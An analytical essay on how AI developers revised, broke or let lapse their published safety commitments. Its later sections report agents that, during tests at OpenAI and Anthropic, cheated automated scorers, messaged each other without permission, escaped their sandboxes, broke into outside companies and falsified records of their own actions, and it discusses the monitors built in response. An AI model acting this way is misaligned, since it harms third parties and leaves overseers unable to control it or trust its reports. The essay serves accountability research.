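In February 2025, OpenAI said that its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Two months later, it revised its framework, adding the clause that lets it adjust its requirements after a competitor's release. The timing could suggest that OpenAI was preparing an excuse. But when it first treated a model as High in biology, that July, it switched on the corresponding safeguards. That is some evidence against the suspicion, though it would be stronger if a rival had given OpenAI an occasion to use the clause.

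OpenAI and Google DeepMind moved in opposite directions on persuasion. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking it as a severe risk and left it to measures such as its rules on political campaigning. Five months later Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale. Both companies could read much the same published research, so the evidence probably wasn't decisive for either change. OpenAI's change is harder to correct, because no persuasion test score would now trigger anything in its framework.

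Google DeepMind's 2025 revisions mostly added requirements. Its first framework had let the company choose safeguards case by case. The revisions recommended a level of security for each threshold, which critics could compare with the company's practice. But a new threshold requires little of the company until a model approaches it, and stricter text is only weak evidence that a company will accept unwelcome findings. If the company can move its alert thresholds without publishing a new version, comparing the published versions will not reveal the change.

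### The removal of the pause promise

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic said it would "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not comply with the safety procedures for their level. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) quotes this passage and collects much of the dispute about what happened to the promise.

The promise was still in place in May 2025. Anthropic opened version 2.2 by calling the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless it had measures that would keep the risks acceptable. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready, the company could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If it had no such measures, it would replace the model with a less capable one or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also pause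 the training of any model at least as capable until the security standard was in place. Anthropic thought it would rarely need the harsher steps.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this promise with recommendations for the whole industry, adding that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It kept its existing ASL-3 protections but now promises the stronger safeguards for more dangerous models only if certain conditions about its competitors hold.

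Holden Karnofsky, who had promoted if-then commitments before he joined Anthropic, led the work on the new version. He thinks a unilateral promise to pause was never a good idea and regrets that the first policy gave such a strong impression of one. He says a voluntary pause was never among the main aims of such policies. This fits his Carnegie Endowment piece from the time, in which he suggested that early commitments could include an escape clause for when a less careful competitor was close to building a more capable model.

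Karnofsky's practical objection to the old policy is that he saw no plausible way for Anthropic to build the next level of safeguards in time without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing down about as much. He thinks either would have been bad for Anthropic and for safety. People at Anthropic generally understood the policy to require protection against state-backed hackers once models reached the higher thresholds, and the company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would do so within two years. Karnofsky contrasts this requirement with the target the policy set for work on jailbreaks, which was ambitious but turned out to be achievable.

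He also doubts that anyone can specify in advance when a pause would be right, since that depends on the political climate and on what evidence other people would find convincing. He expected that a lone pause in early 2026 would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its rivals recruit and raise money. But he believes some future circumstances would justify one, and he has a private document about them. Anthropic could publish a list of these circumstances without promising to pause, and readers could then at least see what its beliefs about pausing rule out.

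Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to see it more favourably. They stress that the old promise was always conditional in principle, because it made an exception for careless competitors, and that Anthropic didn't lower any safeguard already in use. But they think Anthropic could have made more promises that didn't depend on its rivals, such as a minimum number of staff for its roadmap's goals or board approval for releasing models above a certain level of ability. They also fear that other companies will cite the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing more about their risks in return.

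According to thezvi, Chris Painter of METR said that Anthropic believed it had to go into triage because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with what models can do. He took this as further evidence that society is unprepared for catastrophic risks from AI. He liked the emphasis on published risk reports and safety goals, but he worried about a "frog-boiling" effect. Under the old policy, a model that crossed a threshold could halt development, and everyone would notice. Without such thresholds, the danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

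Mowshowitz's main complaint is about trust. He accepts that Anthropic was not going to keep its promise and thinks it was right to admit this in advance. But he argues that it still broke a promise people had relied on, and that it should face consequences even if breaking it was the right decision. Without consequences, other companies and governments have less reason to believe the next promise.

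He also argues that the change isn't small, despite the old exception that allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if someone else was passing a threshold carelessly and Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would be small. As Mowshowitz reads the new policy, Anthropic is willing to reach the threshold first.

Mowshowitz writes that if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at significant cost, he will have been wrong and will say so publicly. Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos-class models in early 2026 comes close to such a pause. Amodei says it was expensive, but it delayed a release rather than stopping development, so the two sides could reasonably disagree about whether it counts.

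### Whether staff had called the policy binding

Anthropic always reserved the right to amend its policy, and each version made that clear. The dispute is about what its employees told people.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast". According to thezvi, he also heard employees say that they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from state-backed hackers. Karnofsky later judged that requirement impossible to meet in time.

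Habryka's main written example comes from Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic. When a critic complained that the company's policy didn't make clear when it would pause, Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read the policy. Among other things, he cited the commitment to set conditions for halting beyond ASL-3 by the time the company reached ASL-3. Anthropic dropped a version of that commitment in March 2025.

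Hubinger has since said that he was only describing where the policy's limits were, not claiming that Anthropic would never change them. This is a fair reading of the exchange, since the critic had asked about clarity. But Hubinger had also predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would at some point force Anthropic to pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on the question, and by April 2026 it stood at about zero.

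Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who prefers the new policy, gives the most useful testimony. He thinks critics take Hubinger's comment out of context, but he says that the early policy and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 presented "a much more ironclad view of these commitments" than the new policy does. He calls this poor judgement and includes himself among those at fault. He also accepts that the policy played some part in recruiting people who cared about safety.

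Thomas's admission counts for more than Habryka's recollections alone, because Thomas had nothing obvious to gain by making it. It doesn't show that anyone lied. He says none of the versions made clear what a "commitment" was or how to read one in a document the company expected to amend. Employees may have sincerely believed in a promise that was less firm than they thought. But anyone who took a job at Anthropic or dropped an objection because of that promise was affected in much the same way as if they had been lied to.

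### Weighing the two readings

By February 2026, Anthropic had learned that its thresholds were unclear, that governments were slow and that the next level of security was difficult to reach. But these findings don't show that Anthropic had to give up the promise altogether. Unclear thresholds are a reason to write better ones or use an outside judge, and an impossible security standard is a reason to set one that the company can meet. The policy also already had an exception for careless competitors.

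Karnofsky could reply that smaller repairs would have left Anthropic's teams torn between achievable goals and whatever would make the risk very low. He could add, as Williams and Freund argue, that an exception for competitors tempts a company to play down its own share of the risk. Both points have some force, but the main reason Anthropic gave in the new policy was that a careful company might pause while careless ones set the pace. Anthropic said this had not yet happened, so its reason was a prediction, and it didn't say what would show the prediction to be wrong.

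The timing of the change supports the suspicious reading. Anthropic removed the promise when its leaders thought they might soon have to keep it at a large sacrifice, so it was never tested when it would have been hardest to keep. Defenders of the change can fairly say that waiting would have been worse, since a company that rewrites its policy just before a dangerous launch deserves less trust than one that does so early.

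Anthropic disclosed the change well when it came, explaining its reasons and admitting that parts of the old approach had failed. It was less open beforehand. Thomas says that staff had wide access to early discussion of something like the new policy from January 2025. Anthropic published two more versions of the policy that spring and repeated the promise on the first page of the second. It had not necessarily decided on the change by then, and thezvi reports that the board approved the revision only shortly before its release. Still, Anthropic could have told readers in May 2025 that it was reconsidering its best-known commitment.

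The new policy does worst on testability. Under the old one, an employee or auditor could in principle have shown that Anthropic was training a model without the safeguards it had promised, even though Anthropic decided which safeguards a model needed. The new policy's conditional promises to delay depend on facts about competitors that few people can establish. Outsiders can check whether Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports on time and meets its roadmap goals, which is a real gain. But the company could do both while training a model it considers dangerous.

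On balance, Anthropic used real lessons to justify a larger change than those lessons supported. The revision corrected some of the company's beliefs about how safety policies work, and it also protected the company from a test it expected to fail.

Anthropic's staff have also given conflicting explanations. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher whom thezvi quotes, says the company misjudged how favourable the environment for policy and coordination would be by now. If that was the reason, Anthropic should restore the promise when the environment improves, and it could say how much cooperation that would take. If Karnofsky is right that the promise was a mistake from the start, more cooperation would be no reason to restore it in its old form. The heads of several rival companies endorsed a slowdown in September 2026, after the July version of the policy took effect, so Anthropic's next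 revision should give some indication of which explanation the company accepts.

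## Finding commitments that lapsed without being revised

A reader who compares old and new frameworks will miss some broken commitments, because the developer never rewrote them. The deadline passes, the company publishes nothing, and the promise stays on its website as if it were still in force.

To find these lapses, a reader can list every promise that contains a date or a number and look for what was promised. If it is missing, the reader can look for a notice that the plan had changed. Suppose the hypothetical developer promises a quarterly report on attempts to get past its filter. It publishes reports in January and April, but not in July. If it announced no change, the commitment lapsed. If it announced in June that it would now report twice a year, it revised the commitment, and the reader can judge that revision like any other.

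This method finds lapses only in promises specific enough to check. A promise to take safety seriously has no due date, so no one can show that a company missed it. A company with several known lapses may simply have made more checkable promises than a company with none.

### What the scorecards measure

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from fifteen AI companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turns the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. It looks for the answers in what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024.

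The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, and Apple came last with 13. The weakest area was the security of model weights, where the average was 17 percent and eleven companies scored zero. (One table in the paper gives 23 percent, but only because it awards full marks to Palantir, which the text lists among the zeros.)

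Two of the researchers independently scored every company, and they agreed on 76 percent of the answers before discussing the rest. They attribute much of the disagreement to the wording of the commitments, one of which has companies "commit generally" to protecting children, among other things. So some of the commitments were probably too vague for anyone to show that a company had broken them.

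A low score doesn't prove bad conduct, because only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish evidence, and a company may have good reason to keep its security measures secret. A high score doesn't prove good conduct either. The average for watermarking was 92 percent partly because companies that make no audio or images got the points automatically. OpenAI earned the point for advancing safety research, although press reports from the same period accused it of depriving its best-known safety team of computing power. The researchers had deliberately left press reports and leaks out of the scoring.

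The Seoul commitments are easier to check, because each company agreed to publish a framework by the AI summit in France in February 2025. The companies also promised to explain publicly any change in their approach, so a company that missed the date and said nothing broke both promises. METR compared three frameworks in August 2024, and by the following March METR (2025) counted twelve, including a draft from xAI, so the deadline seems to have had some effect.

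Progress then stopped. In November 2025, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reported that eight of the signatories, which by then numbered twenty, had published no framework. The eight included all three Chinese signatories. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six companies without a framework, including Mistral and Zhipu AI. It adds that IBM has only summarised its existing practices and that Samsung has published a framework for AI on its devices.

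The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the original sixteen signatories had failed to fulfil some part of the promise, including Meta, even though it had published a framework.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the text of the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere lowest with 8, and the median was 18. They accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field, but a company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54. Most frameworks, they found, also use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, including pausing development, and a commitment worded this way can lapse without anyone being able to tell.

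The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest of these assessments. It was published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and Meta got a D+. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Mistral and Z.ai still hadn't published a framework well over a year after the deadline.

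The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. For example, it records Anthropic's framework as "substantially implemented" based on Anthropic's own answer to a survey.

| Assessment | What it scores | Result | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 16 companies' own publications, against the White House commitments | Mean 53%; range 13–83% | Whether the publications are accurate and complete |
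| METR | Whether a company has published a framework | Twelve frameworks by December 2025 | What the framework requires and whether the company follows it |
| Stelling and colleagues | The text of twelve frameworks | Median 18%; range 8–34% | Whether the company does what the text says |
| Future of Life Institute | Nine companies' documents, benchmark results, incidents and survey answers | C+ to F | Whether practices that outsiders can't see match the documents |

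### Why a promise may lapse

A lapse shows that a promise didn't bind the company in practice, but it is much weaker evidence about how the company holds its beliefs. The person responsible may have left, a reorganisation may have split up the team, or the work may have taken longer than planned. Outsiders can see that the hypothetical developer's July report is missing, but not why. If it is missing because its only author resigned, the developer is careless but may still be quite willing to admit that its filter fails. The developer is protecting its belief from evidence if the report is missing because testers got past the filter forty times that spring.

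How a developer responds when asked about a lapse is often the best clue. When Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days late, it reported the lapse and changed the schedule, as a company might after an ordinary slip. It is more suspicious for a developer to reply that it was never obligated, especially if the same reply would excuse the next lapse.

Even an innocent lapse can keep a belief from being tested, because what the developer failed to provide on time is often the evidence that would test it. If a developer publishes a safety report months after releasing a model, the report's readers can no longer influence the decision to release the model.

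### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to work on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. The company pledged to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

Fortune (2024), citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, reported that OpenAI never provided the promised share. They said the company's leadership repeatedly refused the team's requests for processors, even though the team's total budget never came close to 20 percent. In 2026 Tech Brew summarised a New Yorker investigation that put the share at about 1 to 2 percent, on the company's oldest hardware.

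In a 2024 letter answering questions about its safety practices, OpenAI said it had committed the 20 percent to AI safety, without limiting it to this team. Goldman (2024), citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI was folding the team into its wider research. OpenAI could therefore still have kept the pledge after the team was gone, if researchers elsewhere in the company got the computing power. But this broader pledge is also much easier to meet, since training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests might count towards it.

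OpenAI's pledge was ambiguous from the start. According to Quartz, one source said that OpenAI never made clear whether it meant 20 percent or 5 percent a year for four years, a fourfold difference. It is also unclear what total the New Yorker's figure is a percentage of. If it refers to all the computing power OpenAI had at the time, and that total had tripled since July 2023, then 2 percent of it would equal 6 percent of the July 2023 total, enough to meet the pledge if it meant 5 percent a year. The reports are good evidence that the team got far less than it had expected, but OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by stating how many processor-hours it would provide each year.

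The pledge rested on a belief that controlling very capable AI was an urgent problem and would take a lot of computing power. The reports describe refused requests and competition with products, not a research finding that the work needed less computing power. So the episode shows that the promise was weak, but not whether OpenAI had abandoned the belief, still held it, or had stopped thinking about it. The four years run until July 2027, and OpenAI could still publish what it has spent. An exchange in Tech Brew's summary isn't encouraging, though. An OpenAI representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing," when the New Yorker asked to speak with researchers working on existential safety.

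A more recent dispute concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026 as its first model rated High for cybersecurity. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, Gallagher argues that this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment under OpenAI's framework. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant these safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. It added that it had no robust way to test for that ability. On OpenAI's reading, the requirement might therefore never take effect. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. OpenAI did disclose the problem, but only deep inside the model's safety report.

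### The late documentation of Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to everyone, free of charge, on March 25, 2025. It promoted the model as its most capable yet but published nothing about its safety tests. *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a chronology by PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, records what followed. On April 3, Google's head of product for Gemini said the company considered the release "experimental". On April 16, 22 days after the release, Google published a model card, a short report on the model and its safety tests. The card didn't mention outside testing. On April 28, Google added that "third party external testers" had taken part, without naming them.

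Fortune (2025) reported in early April that the missing card broke promises Google had made to the US government and at an international summit. Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had reneged was "inaccurate" and that a more detailed report would follow once the final version was fully available. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the six-page card "meager". The longer report appeared in late June. In August, according to Fortune (2025), British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust and asked it to define clearly when it considers a model deployed.

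Google has a reasonable defence on timing. It promised at Seoul to assess a model's risks before deploying it, and it says it had tested this one internally. It had not promised to publish the assessment on the day of release, and the White House commitment on public reporting doesn't set a date either. PauseAI accuses Google of violating only the spirit of the Seoul promise on assessment.

The group's other charge is stronger. Google had promised to explain "how, if at all," outside bodies such as governments take part in assessing its models. It could have kept this promise in one sentence, even by saying that no government was involved. But Google didn't answer when Fortune asked about the role of the UK's AI Security Institute, and according to PauseAI, none of the reports Google published by June explained this either.

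The delay alone could easily have happened because Google was releasing models faster than its staff could document them. The label "experimental" is more worrying, because Google could apply it to any model before the final version, however many people are using it. In the meantime, outsiders who doubted that the model was safe would have no test results to examine. In this case Google did eventually publish them, so it only delayed outside scrutiny of its belief that the model was safe.

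Fortune noted that Meta's card for Llama 4 that spring was about as brief as Google's. OpenAI said that it would not publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model". OpenAI at least made its decision public, so critics could dispute the reason.

A similar argument about labels arose in February 2026, when Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for difficult reasoning. Gallagher reports that the update scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". Google first told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. It later said that its further evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card,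 and Gallagher infers that the improved Deep Think had already been running on this new model. If she is right, the gap in documentation had shrunk from 22 days to seven, but for that week Google was using Gemini 3 Pro's test results to defend its release of Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think.

### xAI's missed deadline

xAI published a draft framework in February 2025, which Gallagher describes as largely placeholders, and set itself a deadline of May 10 for the final version. Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported the Midas Project's finding that the date had passed without one. In July xAI released its new model Grok 4 without a safety report, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, recounts. The finished framework of xAI (2025) is dated August 20. It came 102 days after the company's own deadline and about six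 months after the one set at Seoul.

In the framework's opening lines, xAI says that it "seriously considers safety and security" while developing its models and that it plans to keep reviewing its policy. These lines describe the company's attitude but don't explain the delay.

Missing the deadline didn't contradict any claim xAI had made about the safety of its models, so it isn't evidence that the company was shielding such a claim from evidence. A young company in a hurry to catch up with its rivals may simply have put the document last. But Musk has called AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and his company still released a new model before it had finished the rules for judging whether its models were safe. He may believe what he says, and might revise it if the evidence changed, but the belief doesn't seem to have influenced the schedule much.

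xAI has since kept its framework up to date. It issued a new version on December 30, 2025, which it says complies with California's transparency law, and another on June 30, 2026. Its wider record has not recovered. The Future of Life Institute lowered its overall grade from D to F and reports that xAI failed to return its survey for the first time since the first edition. According to WIRED, several safety groups argued in a letter that xAI's poor record could affect how investors see SpaceX, which had acquired it and was preparing to go public.

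The Future of Life Institute found no procedure linking a breach of xAI's thresholds to its decisions about releasing models, though its evidence predates the June version of xAI's framework. xAI now has a framework, but a reader who checks only that it exists would miss a gap like this.

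## What developers changed after incidents contradicted their safety claims

A developer decides which tests to run on its models and can rewrite a commitment before a model fails a test, but it can't select incidents in the same way. When a model under its control harms someone, the developer has to explain what went wrong, and it can usually blame some fault in the set-up.

Sometimes the set-up is to blame. Suppose a customer of the hypothetical developer gets weapons advice because an engineer left the filter off. The developer can check this explanation by sending the same request with the filter on. If the filter blocks it, the developer can keep believing that the filter works, but not that its staff always switch it on. If the developer never repeats the request, the engineer's mistake is only a convenient auxiliary assumption to blame.

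In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic had to explain why models being tested had broken into other organisations' systems. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents involving agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves, across all the major AI companies.

### The July breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software, and it had meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the agents found ways to exchange messages, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's research systems. No human had told them to do this. Agents running an unreleased research model did most of it.

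The incident contradicted a belief behind OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, that a model below the Critical level needs little protection until people outside the company can use it. The framework requires safeguards during development only for Critical models, and OpenAI otherwise promises them before deployment. OpenAI had not rated the research model Critical and had no plans to release it, so the company does not seem to have broken a promise in the framework.

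A critic could argue that the model should have been rated Critical. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) summarises the threshold as independently finding unknown flaws in secure systems, or attacking well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. The July agents found unknown flaws and used them against a real company. Yet OpenAI gave no model a Critical rating until September, when *Path to Astra* announced it for Astra, which had no part in the breach. In August, the company had said only that it could not rule out that rating for Astra.

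OpenAI could answer that Hugging Face was not a hard enough target, or that hundreds of agents had pooled their work to do what none could have done alone. The second answer may well be true, but it would mean the framework has a gap, because a threshold for what one model can do is not much use if the company runs thousands of copies that can find ways to cooperate.

### How OpenAI's explanation changed

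On July 21, OpenAI (2026) first described the breach as a "security incident during model evaluation". Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's early explanation that the models had no malicious intent and had acted only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". According to this explanation, the models had pursued the right goal too far.

By August 26, OpenAI had revised its explanation to blame four patterns in its models' behaviour: cheating to get higher scores, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting one another's goals. It found that attempts to probe the limits of the test environment had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had then reinforced this behaviour.

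This admission is good evidence that OpenAI was not simply protecting itself. A company that blames its training has reason to worry about every model it trained in a similar way, which is a bigger problem than having to fix a faulty test.

OpenAI also blamed its own handling of early warnings, which was the main news in the technical report according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May, one of its teams noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. In early July, the agents overloaded a shared system until it failed. The security team repaired it and testing resumed, but the leaders handling the problem did not know how significant the messages were. The attack on Hugging Face began on July 11. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, three days before an internal alert led OpenAI to investigate.

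OpenAI had programs that monitored its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it had not run them on these tests. It had focused on internal use of its best models and on its most advanced training runs, which it considered riskier. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters the company had underestimated the model, according to The Next Web.

OpenAI therefore acted on a belief about where the danger lay and gave it up when events contradicted it. That is how a developer should treat an expectation. But OpenAI had not said beforehand what would refute the belief, and the events that changed its mind harmed another company.

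### What OpenAI changed and what it cost

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It checked each kind of work before resuming it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until it had more evidence that its models behaved as intended.

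Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, who oversees safety research at OpenAI, said the affected work would have to wait as long as it took to meet the new requirements. Such a condition is better than a fixed delay because it makes resuming work depend on what the company finds. But neither of OpenAI's August posts specified how much evidence would be enough to start the largest run. According to *Path to Astra*, OpenAI started it on August 28, and outsiders had no published standard for judging that decision.

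The company now monitors all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. If the monitors raise their most serious kind of alert, staff are expected to pause the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In May, by contrast, nothing would stop until someone recognised that the agents' messages were dangerous.

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. The Next Web overstates this as "a fifth of the machine". If the monitored activity took up a third of OpenAI's computing power, monitoring would add about 7 percent to the total. OpenAI also reports "great cost and delays" to its research without giving a figure. It made the changes partly in response to the breach and partly to prepare for Astra. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness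 Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI presented them as part of a wider tightening of standards.

OpenAI replayed the recorded activity to see whether the monitoring would have helped in July. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The result is encouraging, but the test was not severe. OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors' detection of that kind of behaviour, so they were likely to do well on the incident itself.

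A fairer test came on September 20, when a network configuration mistake let a model in training reach the internet. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The company had said in August that it aimed to raise alerts within 30 minutes, and it could not have tuned its monitors to an event that had not yet happened. Its explanation of the July breach had therefore led to a prediction that came true. However, one success doesn't show how often the monitors miss something, and an escape that nobody noticed would not be counted.

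The same event counted against another claim OpenAI made in August, that it had designed its new network controls so that one compromised component could not by itself give a model access to the internet. A single mistake was apparently enough to give a model that access. OpenAI could say that it had only begun to install the controls, and an account of which ones were in place that day would show whether this explains the failure.

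OpenAI responded by stopping the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT Home. Because the model had gained only limited access, OpenAI could have played down the event by correcting the one setting and carrying on. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI says the pause hurt it competitively. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it gives as an example of a model that needed more time to meet its safety standards.

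### Whether the rewritten framework has appeared

OpenAI said it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework to cover both training and deployment and to reflect what future models could do, though news reports in August described the change as a rewrite. On September 28, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said a framework to codify these practices was still in progress.

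The posts listed on OpenAI's *Safety* page from October 7 to November 9 include an updated specification of how its models should behave, but no new Preparedness Framework. On November 18, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which describes its current practices. OpenAI therefore appears to have still not published the rewritten framework three months after announcing the rewrite.

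OpenAI's November practices go beyond the April 2025 framework. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use and another before public release. OpenAI trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of the research environment. It says the July breach showed that it should not rely on isolation alone, openly giving up an earlier belief. IT Home adds that a new control can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to do so.

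Some of these claims are easy to test. If the shutdown took ten minutes, or OpenAI's own models kept escaping, the relevant claim would be false, and OpenAI could publish the results of both tests. The main judgement is harder to check, because OpenAI decides at each stage whether the protections are "sufficient" for the model. It says its Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, but doesn't say whether that review is required.

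The delay matters because the old framework still doesn't require much of what OpenAI now does. If the company stopped monitoring tests of models below Critical next year, it would depart from its blog posts but not clearly from its framework. Drafting rules after a serious failure takes time, and OpenAI was right to change its practice first. But readers can't yet tell what thresholds the new rules will set, who will judge whether they are met, or what exceptions will apply.

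### The outside investigation

OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI and worked from the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of individual agents' reasoning and actions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack.

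Their findings support part of the explanation that blames the set-up. Most of the agents that looked for a way to cheat had unintentionally been given tasks that were impossible to solve. OpenAI's own figures are consistent with this, since its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. The attack might never have started without the impossible tasks.

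But the broken tasks can't fully explain the attack. Many agents recognised that it was outside their task's scope and joined in anyway. OpenAI also found that some agents read the same messages and refused to take part, a few of them calling the attack unethical. Their refusals show that the situation didn't force the others to attack.

Wijk and colleagues also disagree with OpenAI about what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI names the agents' search for solutions online as a primary cause. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to understand the automated scorer so that they could fool it. Most agents already had the answers they needed but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had got them. OpenAI describes this too, so the disagreement is partly one of emphasis.

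The right remedy depends on what the agents are trying to do. If they are only trying to get the answers, OpenAI can hide the answers better and remove the impossible tasks. But agents trying to deceive whatever is judging them might also try to deceive the monitors OpenAI now relies on. The agents researched how to alter the records of their own actions, and about 7 percent of the records the investigators evaluated contained some falsification, all of it on a small scale. OpenAI's case for its monitoring should therefore include tests against agents trying to falsify the information the monitors receive.

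The investigators acknowledge that their investigation was limited. OpenAI restricted it to the period from June 26 to July 13, and nearly everything they read dated from July 7 or later. The scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems and the company's planned remedies. The investigators could therefore check what the agents did during the attack, but not whether training had caused it or whether the new safeguards would prevent another.

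OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note otherwise. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. The investigators stand by their conclusions, but say that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their judgements in drafting and editing.

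### Anthropic's misconfiguration explanation

On July 30, after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic revealed that its own models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests, with the first break-in in April. A letter from the office of US Congress member Greg Casar summarises the company's account. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. An outside contractor, Irregular, was running the tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic had left the test environment connected.

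Anthropic then told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals", according to Nathan Calvin in the list of complaints that thezvi reprints. Calvin adds that Anthropic later walked back this statement. Dario Amodei accepts that the company could have handled the matter better.

There is a reasonable case for the original explanation, because a model told it is in a closed exercise may assume that every system it can reach is part of the exercise. Attacking a real company would then be an honest mistake. The July agents at OpenAI are harder to excuse, because some of them had written that they were attacking a real third party.

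However, the internet connection explains only how the models could reach real systems. Whether it also explains why they attacked depends on what they believed, and judging that requires evidence from their reasoning. Anthropic's explanation would be supported if a model stopped when it noticed that its target was a real business. If it noticed and continued, its goals or judgement were at fault, and correcting the connection would not fix that problem.

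Anthropic also assured Casar that the safeguards on its public products "would have prevented the behavior identified in these three incidents". In a follow-up letter, Casar objected that nobody outside the company could evaluate this claim while Anthropic withheld the logs, and that Anthropic had mentioned follow-up experiments without sharing the results. His objection seems right. The models' behaviour may have been innocent, but Congress did not have the evidence to check Anthropic's account.

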